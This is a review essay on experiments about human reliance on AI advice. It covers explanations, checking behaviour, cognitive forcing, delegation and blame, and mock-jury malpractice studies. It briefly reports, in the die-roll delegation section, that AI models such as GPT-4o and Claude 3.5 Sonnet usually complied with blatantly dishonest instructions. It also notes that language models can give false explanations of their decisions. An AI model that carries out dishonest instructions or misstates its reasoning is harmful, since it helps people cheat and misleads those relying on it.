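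Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, report that clinicians were right about 73 per cent of the time without help. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when it came with heat maps. They also built deliberately biased models, including one that gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. These lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and heat maps did not reverse this loss, even when they highlighted something irrelevant such as low bone density.

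Those heat maps gave true information about a bad model, but the clinicians could not use it. Jabbour commented that "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating". The clinicians saw a coloured patch over a bone, with nothing to tell them that the model was using age as a shortcut. They were in much the same position as Herbert with his chart of 300 coded features, except that a heat map looks easy to read, so they had less reason to ask for help.

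In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive-care doctors reviewed the records of patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. For each patient, they saw either no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI system's dose, or the AI's dose with a list of the factors behind it.

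Compared with no advice, the AI's advice moved the doctors' fluid doses by an average of 90 millilitres an hour without an explanation and 85 with one. For the blood-pressure drug, the shift was the same with and without an explanation. Such cases have no agreed correct dose, so the experiment measured influence and could not show overreliance. But it counts against the idea that explanations always make advice more persuasive. Perhaps the recommendation alone had already moved the doctors as far as they would go. Some doctors also commented that the factors listed in the explanation made little physiological sense.

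Doctors may not need a reason to defer to a system. Nagendran and colleagues mention a study in which only 10 per cent of 50 general practitioners rejected wrong AI advice about a skin problem. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) cites experiments in which people trusted algorithmic recommendations without being told how the algorithm worked. When people will act on a recommendation alone, an explanation cannot be what led them to act, although it may still change how they defend the decision afterwards.

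In the antidepressant study *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, the deliberately wrong recommendations were the drugs that five experts had rated lowest for each patient. According to Nagendran and colleagues' summary, adding explanations did not protect clinicians from this poor advice either.

### Whether explanations replace checking

Most of these experiments record only the final decision. To tell whether people treat an explanation as a licence, researchers also need to know whether they checked less. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) measured checking in *Show me the evidence*, a fact-checking experiment with 208 online participants. Each person saw eight claims, such as one that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. A language model judged each claim true or false, and half of its judgements were wrong.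 Participants could use the model's judgement or choose to do more research, and could open the two documents the model had relied on.

One group read an explanation of the verdict, a second read an explanation of why the model was more or less certain, and a third read only a sentence restating the verdict and the certainty score.

| What people read | Used right advice | Used wrong advice | Opened all the evidence |
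|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| Explanation of the certainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |
| Restatement only | 73% | 36% | 83% |

The small differences in the use of advice could easily be due to chance. The difference in the last column is much larger. People who had a real explanation were far less likely to open all the evidence, yet they accepted wrong advice about as often as people who had read more.

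The result has two possible interpretations. Participants may have used the explanations as good summaries, which saved them reading without making their decisions worse. Several said they had spotted errors in the model's logic by reading its explanation. But the explanations may instead have made participants feel that they had checked. Someone who opens fewer documents and does equally well on average could still do worse when the crucial fact appears only in a document they didn't open.

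Checking was also unusually easy and worthwhile in this experiment, because the evidence was one click away and the model was wrong half the time. Warren and colleagues note that in earlier studies, where people had to follow links to outside sources, only 10 to 28 per cent did so. An officer may let an explanation replace much more of her checking if her model is usually right and she has to request bank statements from another department.

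Eye-tracking evidence supports the same conclusion. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) recorded where people looked while they decided whether to accept an AI system's changes to a shift plan. Explanations drew their eyes away from the plan but did not significantly change how often they accepted the advice or how confident they felt. The paper concludes that people took the explanation as reassurance instead of evaluating it. That is a reasonable inference, but people may also look at a plan less because a good explanation has told them where to look.

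*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found that, in negative cases, clinicians recommended a confirmatory test 51 per cent of the time when an AI system listed how much each symptom had contributed to its prediction, and 30 per cent of the time when they used the Centor score, a standard checklist for strep throat. This seems to count against the idea that explanations simply make people feel free to stop checking. But no group saw the AI's prediction without an explanation, so the extra tests may reflect caution about AI rather than the effect of its explanations.

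### Explanations with no content

If people treat an explanation as permission to act, an empty one might work nearly as well as a real one. The idea comes from an experiment that the psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues published in 1978, in which someone asked to go ahead of people waiting at a photocopier. When the request was small, people agreed about as often to "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing, as to a real reason, and more often than when they heard no reason. When the request was larger, the empty reason worked no better than giving no reason.

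Researchers now call such explanations "placebic", after placebos. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* cites work in which people trusted AI systems more when given a justification, whatever it contained. Nagendran and colleagues describe an experiment that measured behaviour. People moved further towards a model's answer when it came with an explanation, and just as far for poor explanations as for good ones. The experimenters suggested that the presence of an explanation had reassured people who never assessed its quality.

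This is the most direct behavioural evidence for a licence, because a poor explanation gives people little help in finding the right answer. If it still changes what they do, something other than its content is influencing them. Evidence about trust is less direct. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), 213 people reported more trust in a system when it gave explanations, whether in pictures, rules or ordinary language, and the three formats did not differ significantly. A licence would produce similar gains across formats, but so would three equally informative formats.

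Other results suggest that the presence of an explanation is often not enough to make people rely on a model. In the maze experiments, people who saw long written directions accepted wrong answers no more often than people who saw no explanation. The restatement in the fact-checking experiment ("The AI system has judged this claim to be False, with 31% certainty") was also close to an empty explanation. People who read it then opened most of the evidence, and they complained that the restatement told them too little.

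The photocopier experiment suggests how to reconcile these findings. People seem to accept an empty reason when little is at stake or when they were already inclined to agree, and to examine the reason more closely when the request would inconvenience them. Spillner and colleagues found a similar pattern by accident. To catch careless participants, they hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer inside one explanation, and 87 per cent missed it. In that case, the model had agreed with everyone's first answer. In general, people spent about half as long on their final decision when the model agreed with them as when it disagreed.

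An officer who already leans towards refusing is therefore the least likely to read the reasons closely. She may still remember that reasons were given and feel more certain of her decision, even though she did not use them to check it.

### Asking people why they followed the advice

Acceptance rates cannot show whether someone felt justified, gave up, or found the argument convincing. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) asked people directly. They recruited 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience and gave them questions from the US medical licensing exam. After answering, participants read an analysis by one of eight language models and could then change their answer.

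The analyses raised overall accuracy from 45.7 to 57.5 per cent. On average, people changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in 2.8 per cent of cases. In 58.9 per cent of the explanations the researchers classified, participants said they had deferred to the AI as a reliable or expert source.

One participant gave up a correct answer about cervical cancer because a phrase in the analysis, "leading to the disruption of normal cell cycle regulation", made another option seem possible. This is closer to a licence than deferring to an expert is, because someone who cites the cell cycle has adopted a reason they can repeat as their own, whereas someone who says "the AI knows more than I do" is trying to shift responsibility to the AI. By this measure, deference to authority was more common.

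The evidence has two weaknesses. Every participant read an analysis, so we can't tell how many would have changed their minds after seeing only the model's answer. Cheng and colleagues also revealed the correct answers before asking for reasons, and a participant who has just learned that they abandoned the right answer has a motive to blame the AI's authority. It would be better to ask people to justify their decision before they know the outcome, as the officer must when she writes to an applicant.

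Bansal and colleagues also asked participants how they had used the AI. Of the analysed answers from people who had seen explanations, 42 per cent acknowledged using them, but only 5 per cent described using them to check the AI's reasoning. Another 9 per cent used the highlighted words to read the reviews faster. The question was open-ended, so people may have checked the reasoning without mentioning it.

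People may also be poor judges of what influenced them. The intensive-care doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations at only about 2 out of 5, and these ratings were unrelated to how closely each doctor followed the explained advice. An officer could therefore be sincere but mistaken in saying that she hardly looks at the reasons, or that she always weighs them.

### Making people decide first

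If explanations discourage checking, a bank could require the officer to record her own decision before she sees the model's, or make her wait before the advice appears. Researchers call designs that interrupt quick agreement "cognitive forcing".

In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that three forcing designs reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that the forcing designs also made people reject more of the model's correct advice, and that participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Spillner and colleagues cite two other studies in which people answered before seeing the AI's advice. These people agreed with the AI less often in Fogliato and colleagues' study and made better decisions in Green and Chen's.

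Less agreement with the model can be good or bad, as the invented figures show. Suppose a forcing design brings acceptance of right advice back down from 95 to 85 per cent, and acceptance of wrong advice from 70 to 50 per cent. People then approve four fewer wrong outputs but reject eight more right ones, so correct decisions fall from 82 to 78. The change is still worth making if wrongly approving an output does more than twice as much harm as wrongly rejecting one. This could be true when the output is an accusation of fraud that somebody would otherwise have investigated properly.

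Committing to an answer can also make people stubborn. In the study of university students, the longer participants spent on their first answer, the less likely they were to change it. When the model was right and they were wrong, they rejected its advice about half the time. Spillner and colleagues ask whether having to answer first makes people too reluctant to take good advice. They cannot tell from their experiment, because everyone in this analysis answered first.

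Bansal and colleagues suggest gentler versions, in which a system explains itself only when it disagrees with the person, or summarises the best evidence for each option without recommending any. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes giving supporting explanations only when a person's trust in the system is low. The hypothesis is that this will stop them from rejecting good advice and won't increase overreliance by as much. But a loan officer may have lost trust because she noticed something wrong, and the system would then give her arguments for its recommendation.

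All of these designs except the last slow people down or give them more to read, which removes part of the reason for buying the model. A bank that expects sixty files a day may not accept that. But when the officer records her decision first, she has to find her own reasons before she sees the model's, and the record shows which of her decisions the model changed. Accuracy figures don't measure these benefits. If an applicant later asks why she refused him, she can say what she thought of his file before she saw the score.

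## Experiments on how responsible people feel and whom others blame

An officer who records her own decision before seeing the model's may also feel more responsible for the result. Accuracy figures don't measure this, so researchers ask people how responsible they feel, or describe a harmful decision to them and ask whom they blame.

Most experiments on responsibility and blame leave out explanations. Some vary how much freedom a person has to choose, while others vary the advice or replace a human colleague with an AI system. Of the experiments covered here, only those in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) and *Who Should I Blame?* (Kim and Hinds, 2006) directly tested whether an explanation shifts blame, by varying whether a machine explained itself.

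### Feeling responsible with fewer choices

Faas and colleagues varied how much freedom people had to choose. Their 274 participants watched ten videos of a delivery drone. Each time the drone got into difficulty, for example because its camera broke, participants had up to seven seconds to pick one of six actions or reject them all. An AI system greyed out actions it had classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one, depending on the group. In the last video every action led to a crash, so everyone had experienced a failure before answering questions about responsibility.

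People left with one action felt much less responsible than everyone else, while those with two actions did not differ significantly from those with six. The one-action group also felt they had done less to cause the crash and had understood less about the situation. These two feelings roughly match the philosophers' conditions of control and knowledge.

It is less clear whether these people held the AI more responsible instead. According to the paper's abstract, judgments of the AI and its developer did not change between the groups. But in the results, people with one action and people with six differed significantly in their judgments of the AI, though not of the developer. Participants rated each party on a separate scale, so they could rate themselves lower without rating anyone else higher.

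Nobody could have prevented the last crash, so people with six actions had no more control over it than people with one. Those with six felt more responsible because they could choose between actions on the screen, even though none would have helped. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to provide such pseudo-choices. People with one action could refuse it, but this would not save the drone, and they refused in only 22 of 700 decisions.

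The loan officer can approve or refuse, and either choice settles the application, so she is more like the overseers who had two actions than those who had one. She would probably feel responsible for a refusal even if sixty files a day left her no time to consider approving. The experiment cannot show how an explanation would affect that feeling, because an explanation changes what she knows but not her options.

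Onlookers also seem to consider how much a person could do when assigning blame. In an experiment described by NC State, Furlough, Stokes and Gillan varied a robot's autonomy. When the researchers said the robot was autonomous and a human was only monitoring it, participants usually blamed the robot for an error. A bank might therefore protect its officers from blame by describing them as monitors of the model, even if the description is inaccurate.

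### Sharing a mistake with an AI teammate

In four studies with 1,801 people, Nyilasy and colleagues found that participants took more responsibility for a mistake they shared with an AI system than for one they shared with a human colleague, the opposite of scapegoating the AI. The studies varied whether the teammate was an AI or a person, and the AI gave no explanation.

In the first study, 302 people imagined reviewing loan applications with either an AI system or a colleague. They then read that customers had complained of discrimination and that an audit had found their team responsible. They were not told which member had made the mistake. Each person rated their own responsibility on a slider from 0 ("I am not responsible") to 100 ("I am responsible"). The average was 47.81 with an AI teammate, an almost even split, and 40.81 with a human one, which put most of the responsibility on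 the colleague.

The later studies found larger differences, of 9 to 14 points. In the fourth, some participants judged an employee called Jo and others imagined themselves in Jo's place. The first group gave Jo 64 points when the teammate was an AI and 55 when it was a person. The second group gave themselves 56 and 45. People gave themselves fewer points than others gave Jo in both kinds of team, but having an AI teammate raised the human's share by about the same amount in both groups.

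Someone can use an AI as an excuse and still accept a larger share of responsibility than they would when working with a human colleague. The participants who imagined an AI teammate left it 44 points when the mistake was their own team's and 36 when it was Jo's. This is consistent with a study by Dong and Bocian, described by Hüholt (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains*, which found that people assign more responsibility to an AI for their own wrongdoing than for other people's.

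Nyilasy and colleagues think the AI got a smaller share because it seemed less free to act than a person. In the second study, participants' ratings of each teammate's autonomy accounted statistically for a little under half of the effect. The other studies found no sign that the effect arose because AI threatened participants' self-worth or because participants thought the AI had less of a mind. All four studies used imagined mistakes at a bank, and the researchers did not register their predictions in advance.

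The slider may have produced some of the effect. It makes people divide a single total between two parties, which assumes that responsibility is a fixed quantity. Suppose an onlooker rating each party separately would give an employee 30 points of blame whether she worked with a human or an AI, and would give a human teammate 30 points but an AI only 15 because it is a machine.

| Teammate | Blame for the employee | Blame for the teammate | Employee's share on a slider |
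|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| AI | 30 | 15 | 67 |

The employee's share rises from 50 to 67, although the onlooker blames her as much as before. Someone who thinks a machine cannot be responsible would have to put the slider at 100, even if they thought the employee had done nothing wrong.

The spread of the answers fits this account. When the second study described a serious error by two human employees, most answers fell close to the middle, with a standard deviation of 11 points. When one of the two was an AI, the standard deviation was 23 points. Some people may have refused to give the machine any share while others treated it like a colleague.

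Nyilasy and colleagues think people should have split responsibility evenly, since nothing in the stories singled out either teammate. This seems right for two human employees, but it does not follow for an employee and an AI, because if machines cannot be responsible, the two cannot share responsibility.

In *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018) also varied the partner. Participants shared a decision about dividing money with either another person or a machine, but the study found no difference in how responsible or guilty they felt. They knew what they had chosen, whereas the imagined bank employees had to explain a mistake without knowing where it came from. Beliefs about what machines can do may have more influence when people have to guess who went wrong.

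### Handing over the decision

Someone who can hand a decision over completely has more to gain from treating the machine as responsible. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman used a dictator game, in which one person divides money, here 10 dollars, with another who has no say. The person dividing the money could involve ChatGPT, which would then carry out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code. About 35 per cent did so, although it made the experiment much longer. A control group could instead use an ordinary computer program that followed the same procedure, to isolate the effect of the AI's apparent responsibility.

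People who involved ChatGPT gave significantly less. Tontrup and Sprigman conclude that involving it made keeping the money feel less wrong. Since people chose whether to involve ChatGPT, those who did might have wanted to keep more anyway. But people with a generous disposition were more likely to involve it than selfish people were, which counts against this explanation. People who held the AI more responsible were also more likely to use it, but they may have adopted that belief because it suited them.

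In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) varied how people instructed a machine. Participants saw ten die rolls in private and earned 1 to 6 cents for each number reported, so overstating a roll earned them more. Two experiments with about 1,400 people produced nearly the same results, although delegating was compulsory in one and optional in the other.

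| How the numbers were reported | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participant reported them | 95% |
| A machine followed a rule the participant wrote for each roll | About 75% |
| A machine learned from example data the participant chose | About 50% |
| A machine followed a dial the participant set between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

A participant who cheats by writing a rule must tell the machine to report, say, a 2 as a 6. Turning a dial towards profit can have the same effect without the participant spelling it out. Köbis and colleagues argue that this vagueness makes cheating morally easier. They measured cheating, not how responsible participants felt, so they inferred this from what people did. They also counted every setting short of maximum accuracy as at least partial cheating, but some participants may not have seen a moderate setting as an instruction to lie.

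In a further experiment, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, for a machine and for a person. They did not request significantly more cheating from the machine than from the person. This suggests that being able to stay vague matters more than having a machine to instruct.

Machines and people differed much more in how they responded. According to *Tempted to cheat?*, an interview about the research from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, people given blatantly dishonest instructions fully complied only about 25 to 40 per cent of the time, while the AI models usually complied. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, but the human result suggests that the loan officer may refuse if she has to carry out a dishonest policy herself.

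Bank managers who ask for a model that maximises profit, without specifying whom it should refuse, are in a similar position to the people with the dial. An explanation of the refusals could make it harder for the managers to stay vague by showing them what their goal had led to. Köbis and colleagues did not test this.

Hüholt directly measured how responsible people felt. In two experiments with 5,639 people, participants could choose which of two charities would receive a donation, or delegate the choice either to an AI or to another person, depending on their group. In the first experiment, 17 per cent of those offered the AI delegated, compared with 6.75 per cent of those offered a person. In the second, people who delegated reported feeling less responsible, and the difference was larger when they delegated to an AI. People who care less about a decision may be more willing to delegate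 it, which could explain some of this difference.

People also gave different reasons for delegating to the AI than for delegating to a person. In the first experiment, 44 per cent of those who delegated to the AI said that it would make a better decision, compared with only 4 per cent of those who delegated to a person. The wish to hand over responsibility appeared in 19 per cent of the answers about the AI and 44 per cent of those about a person. The groups were small, with about 68 and 27 people, but the differences are large.

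Hüholt found evidence that people adjust their opinion of the AI's ability to suit themselves when the donation is real. Believing that the AI is more capable may let them give up the burden without feeling guilty. A loan officer who says that the model predicts default better than she does may be sincere and right, but she may also hold that belief a little more firmly because it is comfortable.

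People can also protect themselves by avoiding an explanation. In two other experiments, with 393 and 492 people, Hüholt showed participants an AI's decision in either a moral dilemma or a similar case with no moral stakes, then offered them an explanation. Most wanted it, but those who were motivated to defend their existing opinion were less likely to look, especially when the AI had decided differently from them.

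Baum and colleagues think Herbert most needs an explanation when he and the system disagree. If he avoids the explanation because it might unsettle him, he is much like the Herbert who never opened the report on the system's known biases. He may feel less responsible for rejecting April, but on most views of culpable ignorance he deserves more blame than if the company had offered him no explanation.

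### Punishing people who followed bad advice

In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) first had people choose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a climate charity. Some chose without advice, while others chose after reading a text, written by a person or by GPT-4, that recommended one of the two options.

Another 633 people then acted as evaluators. They learned what a decision-maker had chosen, what the advice had recommended and whether a person or an AI had written the advice. They could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and each point spent took three from the decision-maker. The points were worth real money, so punishing someone reduced both people's earnings.

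Evaluators spent an average of 5.41 points punishing a selfish choice that nobody had advised, equivalent to a fine of about 65 pence at the experiment's exchange rate. They spent 4.34 points (about 52 pence) if the decision-maker had followed selfish advice, and 6.12 points (about 73 pence) if the decision-maker had ignored advice to be generous. Following selfish advice therefore reduced the penalty by about a fifth.

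The source of the advice made no difference. The average was 4.33 points after selfish advice from an AI and 4.35 after the same advice from a person. The experiment was large enough that a true difference of more than about a third of a point is unlikely.

Evaluators seem to have reduced punishment partly to reward people for following advice of any kind. They even punished generous people slightly more for ignoring selfish advice from a person (2.24 points) than when those people had received no advice (1.92). But ignoring advice increased punishment over three times as much for selfish people as for generous people. If onlookers treat loan officers the same way, an officer who overrules the model and turns out to be wrong can expect more blame than one who made the same mistake without a model.

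The evaluators knew only what the advice recommended and did not read it, so the experiment cannot show whether a persuasive reason would have reduced the punishment further. If the adviser had written "take the money, the charity will hardly notice", evaluators might have blamed the decision-maker more for accepting such a poor reason, or less because someone had talked them into it.

After each decision about punishment, evaluators also used a slider to divide responsibility between the decision-maker and the adviser. When the decision-maker had followed selfish advice, evaluators gave a human adviser 38 points out of 100 and an AI adviser 36. On this scale, people who followed an AI looked slightly more responsible than people who followed a person, although evaluators punished both groups equally.

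Leib and colleagues suggest that the slider may have encouraged people to think of responsibility as a fixed total to be divided, while the punishment question concerned only the decision-maker. The invented figures for the employee and her teammate illustrate this. If evaluators held the AI less responsible than a human adviser, and the decision-maker equally responsible in both cases, the decision-maker's share would rise while the punishment stayed the same. Alternatively, the two-point difference may have been too small to affect punishment, or evaluators may have been unwilling to pay for more punishment.

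The slider could also explain Nyilasy and colleagues' results, but their differences were several times larger, and their studies had no measure like punishment for comparison. Repeating the studies with a separate scale for each teammate would help test this. If the employee's own rating were still higher with an AI teammate, the slider could not be the whole explanation.

Hüholt also cites a study by Feier and colleagues in which people who delegated a task that turned out badly were punished less if they had delegated it to a machine instead of a person. This need not contradict Leib and colleagues, whose decision-makers read advice and then chose for themselves. Onlookers may be more willing to excuse someone when a machine carried out the act. A loan officer who makes the final decision is more like the people who received advice, even if she feels she has handed the decision over.

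### When the machine gives a reason

People want machines to give reasons. In the stories used in the bail study by Lima and colleagues, either an AI or a human advised the judge. Of all the statements about the adviser's responsibility, participants agreed most strongly that the adviser, human or AI, should justify the advice. They also blamed the two kinds of adviser to a similar degree. But the advisers in the stories gave no reasons, and participants rated only the adviser, not the judge who followed the advice.

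In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima and colleagues varied the explanation itself across three studies with 1,153 people. In the first, 209 people read that an AI system at a firm called Systemy had rejected Taylor, who had applied for a job as a junior software developer. One group got no reason, a second read that Taylor lacked the necessary experience, and a third read that the system had rejected her because she was a woman. Participants then rated how much blame the system, its developer and its "user" deserved, on separate scales from 0 to 6. The user here was Systemy, which deployed the system, not a manager like Herbert who acted on the system's advice.

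The ordinary reason did not change how much participants blamed anyone. The discriminatory reason led them to blame the developer and Systemy more, but not the AI system, even though they recognised the decision as unfair.

The other two studies, with 406 and 538 people, moved the story to a hospital. An AI system classified Taylor, now a patient with symptoms of a heart attack, as non-critical. After eight hours in the waiting room she either received medication or died. The third study added patients with kidney failure and reasons based on race, which doctors have lawfully used in some decisions about kidney disease. These reasons were therefore more realistic than one openly stating that the patient was a woman.

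When Lima and colleagues combined the three studies, an ordinary reason still had no effect on blame for the system, the developer or the deployer. A discriminatory reason raised blame most for the developer, less for the deployer and hardly at all for the system. Blame for the hospital depended more on whether the patient died. Lima and colleagues suggest that people assigned blame according to what each party controlled, since developers can decide how a system reasons and explains itself, while deployers decide where to use it and so how much harm it can do.

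These results count against the earlier prediction that people will blame a system more if it states its reasons. Participants disagreed about whether a machine can be blamed at all. Those who stressed the machine's own part in the decision blamed its developer slightly more than other participants did, and its deployer about as much. Participants rated each party on a separate scale, so they could blame the machine without blaming anyone else less.

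The evidence on this point is mixed. In both hospital studies, participants who did not mention the developer or the hospital when explaining their view of the machine blamed the hospital slightly less than those who did. These are correlations between participants' answers, so they cannot show what would happen if a company persuaded the public to blame its product.

The ordinary reason may have changed nothing because nobody in the stories could use it. The AI system made the decision itself, and no employee read the reason beforehand, so it gave nobody knowledge that might have prevented the harm. In Baum and colleagues' argument, Herbert is blameworthy because he has such knowledge. These studies' results are therefore compatible with that argument being correct, and even with onlookers agreeing with it.

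The discriminatory reason also came too late to prevent anything, but onlookers learned from it that what had happened was worse than it would otherwise have seemed. A developer whose system discriminates could therefore avoid some blame if the system gave a harmless reason instead. Lima and colleagues raise this possibility but find some comfort in their results, because adding an explanation would not be enough unless the developer chose one that hid the discrimination. This is less comforting if false explanations can also arise unintentionally, as tests of language models suggest.

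Kim and Hinds got a different result with a robot. As Lima and colleagues summarise it, people blamed the robot's users less when the robot explained why it had made a mistake, and the effect was larger when the robot was more autonomous. The findings may be compatible because an explanation of a robot's mistake can clear the people working with it by showing that the cause lay elsewhere, whereas "Taylor lacked the necessary experience" does not clear Systemy. If this is right, an explanation's effect on blame depends on whom it implicates.

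None of these experiments had onlookers judge a person who had acted on a model's advice while varying only the reason given with that advice. Kim and Hinds come closest, but their robot explained its own mistake, not a recommendation that someone had followed. Herbert's four screens could be used to test this. Every participant would read that he rejected April on a discriminatory recommendation, and only the screen would differ between groups. Participants would then rate Herbert, the company and the developer on separate scales.

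If onlookers reason as Baum and colleagues do, they will blame Herbert most when he had a true reason that he could read. But they may instead blame him less whenever he had an explanation to point to, even if it was the unreadable chart.

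## Mock-jury experiments on doctors who follow or reject a model

Medicine offers the most thorough tests of how people judge someone who acted on a model's advice, because researchers can ask participants to act as jurors in an invented malpractice case. A doctor who harms a patient is usually negligent only if she fell short of what a reasonably careful doctor would have done in the same situation. Once careful doctors routinely consult a model, its advice can become part of that standard. A patient's lawyer can then question a doctor's decision to overrule the model, and a doctor who followed it can cite its advice in her defense.

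Real malpractice cases are hard to study. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, most claims settle outside the public record, and those that reach court take years. Jurors' views affect settlements too, because both sides negotiate based on the verdict they expect.

### Accepting or rejecting a chemotherapy dose

In 2019 Nicholson Price and two other legal scholars warned that the law's preference for standard care could discourage doctors from following a model that recommends nonstandard treatment. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this with a scenario from the 2019 paper. A patient has ovarian cancer, and the hospital's AI system recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 milligrams every three weeks, or a nonstandard dose of 4,500.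 The doctor accepts the recommendation or gives the other dose, and the treatment harms the patient. Each participant read one of the four versions and rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts appoint medical experts whose opinion often decides whether a doctor was careless, while American jurors choose between experts hired by the two sides.

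Both papers compare the ratings with four models of what people care about:

- **Follow AI:** a doctor is safer if she accepts the advice, whatever it is.
- **Follow standard care:** she is safer if she gives the standard treatment, whatever the AI recommended.
- **Follow both:** each counts in her favour, so accepting standard advice is safest.
- **Discretion:** neither makes much difference.

| What the doctor did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
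|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted standard advice | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Rejected standard advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Accepted nonstandard advice | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected nonstandard advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

The paper misprints the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, which is impossible on a seven-point scale, and its other statistics fit 6.07. Every group thought it more reasonable to accept standard advice than to reject it. In the newer study, people thought it about as reasonable to accept nonstandard advice as to reject it.

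Despite this near tie, the nonstandard advice did affect people's judgments, as comparing doctors who gave the same dose shows. Among Americans in 2023, a doctor scored 0.42 points higher if the AI had recommended the dose she gave, whether that dose was standard or nonstandard. Giving the standard dose added 0.29 points. A doctor who accepted nonstandard advice therefore gained 0.42 for following the AI and lost 0.29 for departing from normal practice, so she scored 0.13 higher than a doctor who rejected it.

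In the 2020 study, the AI's recommendation made a difference of 1.22 points. The later study found the same pattern, but the effect was about two-thirds smaller, and the reason is unclear from the two studies.

Tacconelli and colleagues describe the two responses to nonstandard advice as statistically equivalent. Their test counted any difference smaller than half a standard deviation as equivalent, or about 0.8 of a point for the Americans. This margin is generous, since it exceeds the 0.71-point gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice. Still, the American data suggest that the true difference for nonstandard advice is between 0.1 in favour of rejecting it and 0.4 in favour of accepting it, so it is probably small.

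They conclude that the "follow both" model best describes all three groups, but this is doubtful for the physicians. Physicians rated doctors who accepted the AI's advice as more reasonable overall, but the study found no significant sign that standard care mattered to them. The "follow AI" model predicts that combination. With only 248 physicians, though, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of standard care.

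Every scenario included the AI, so although the ratings show that accepting standard advice looks better than rejecting it, they do not show that a doctor with an AI system is safer than one without.

### Missing what the model found

A team at Brown University led by Michael Bernstein and Grayson Baird included that comparison in an experiment published in NEJM AI in 2025. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that 652 people judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed and 682 judged one who had missed a cancer. In some versions an AI system had also missed the abnormality, and in others it had flagged it. Some participants were also told how often the AI was wrong. The table gives the share who sided with the patient, finding that the radiologist had failed in her duty of care.

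| What participants read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, and 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Mock jurors sided against the radiologist slightly less often when the AI had also missed the bleed than when she had used no AI, but the difference could easily be due to chance. When the AI had flagged the bleed, they sided against her almost 17 percentage points more often than with no AI.

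Jurors may have had good reason to be harsher when the AI warned the radiologist about the bleed, since she then had less excuse for missing it. A reliable AI's failure to find the bleed should also count in her favour, because it suggests the bleed was hard to see. Jurors gave her little credit for this until they knew how rarely the AI's all-clears were wrong.

The AI looks excellent if 1 per cent of its all-clears are wrong and poor if half its alarms are false, yet telling jurors either figure helped the radiologist. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein suggests that people tend to think "AI is magic" and have more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts it once they know it makes mistakes. Jurors may instead have used the figures sensibly. The 1 per cent figure suggests that the bleed was unusually hard to find, and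 the 50 per cent figure suggests that the alarm was weaker evidence than it seemed. But an alarm that is false half the time still leaves a one-in-two chance of bleeding, which is a strong reason to look at the scan again.

Error rates made less difference in the cancer case, where the false-alarm figure lowered the share of participants who sided against the radiologist only from 78.7 to 73.1 per cent, so a defence lawyer could not count on a drop as large as the 24 points in the brain-bleed case. The researchers suggest that participants may have seen the two conditions and their outcomes as differing in seriousness.

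### Reading the scan twice

The team's next experiment, reported in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (Nature Health, 2026), changed how the radiologist worked. In it, 282 people read about a patient with signs of a stroke. The AI had correctly flagged the patient's scan, but the radiologist reported no bleeding. The patient then received a drug against blood clots, which made the bleeding worse and caused irreversible brain damage.

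In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, she read it before and after seeing the result, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times. Of the 142 people who judged the single reading, 106 (74.7 per cent) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of the 140 (52.9 per cent) who judged the double reading. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that the lower figure is about the same as when no AI was involved.

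The radiologist who read the scan twice did more work and also formed her own opinion before seeing the AI's. Jurors could have given her credit for either. A version of the experiment in which she read the scan twice after seeing the AI's result would help separate the two effects.

The result suggests that a loan officer who records her own decision first might also face less blame if she overrules the model and is wrong. But the mock jurors were responding to a description of the procedure. A hospital could require two readings without allowing extra time for them and still benefit in court, although a hurried first reading would do little for its patients.

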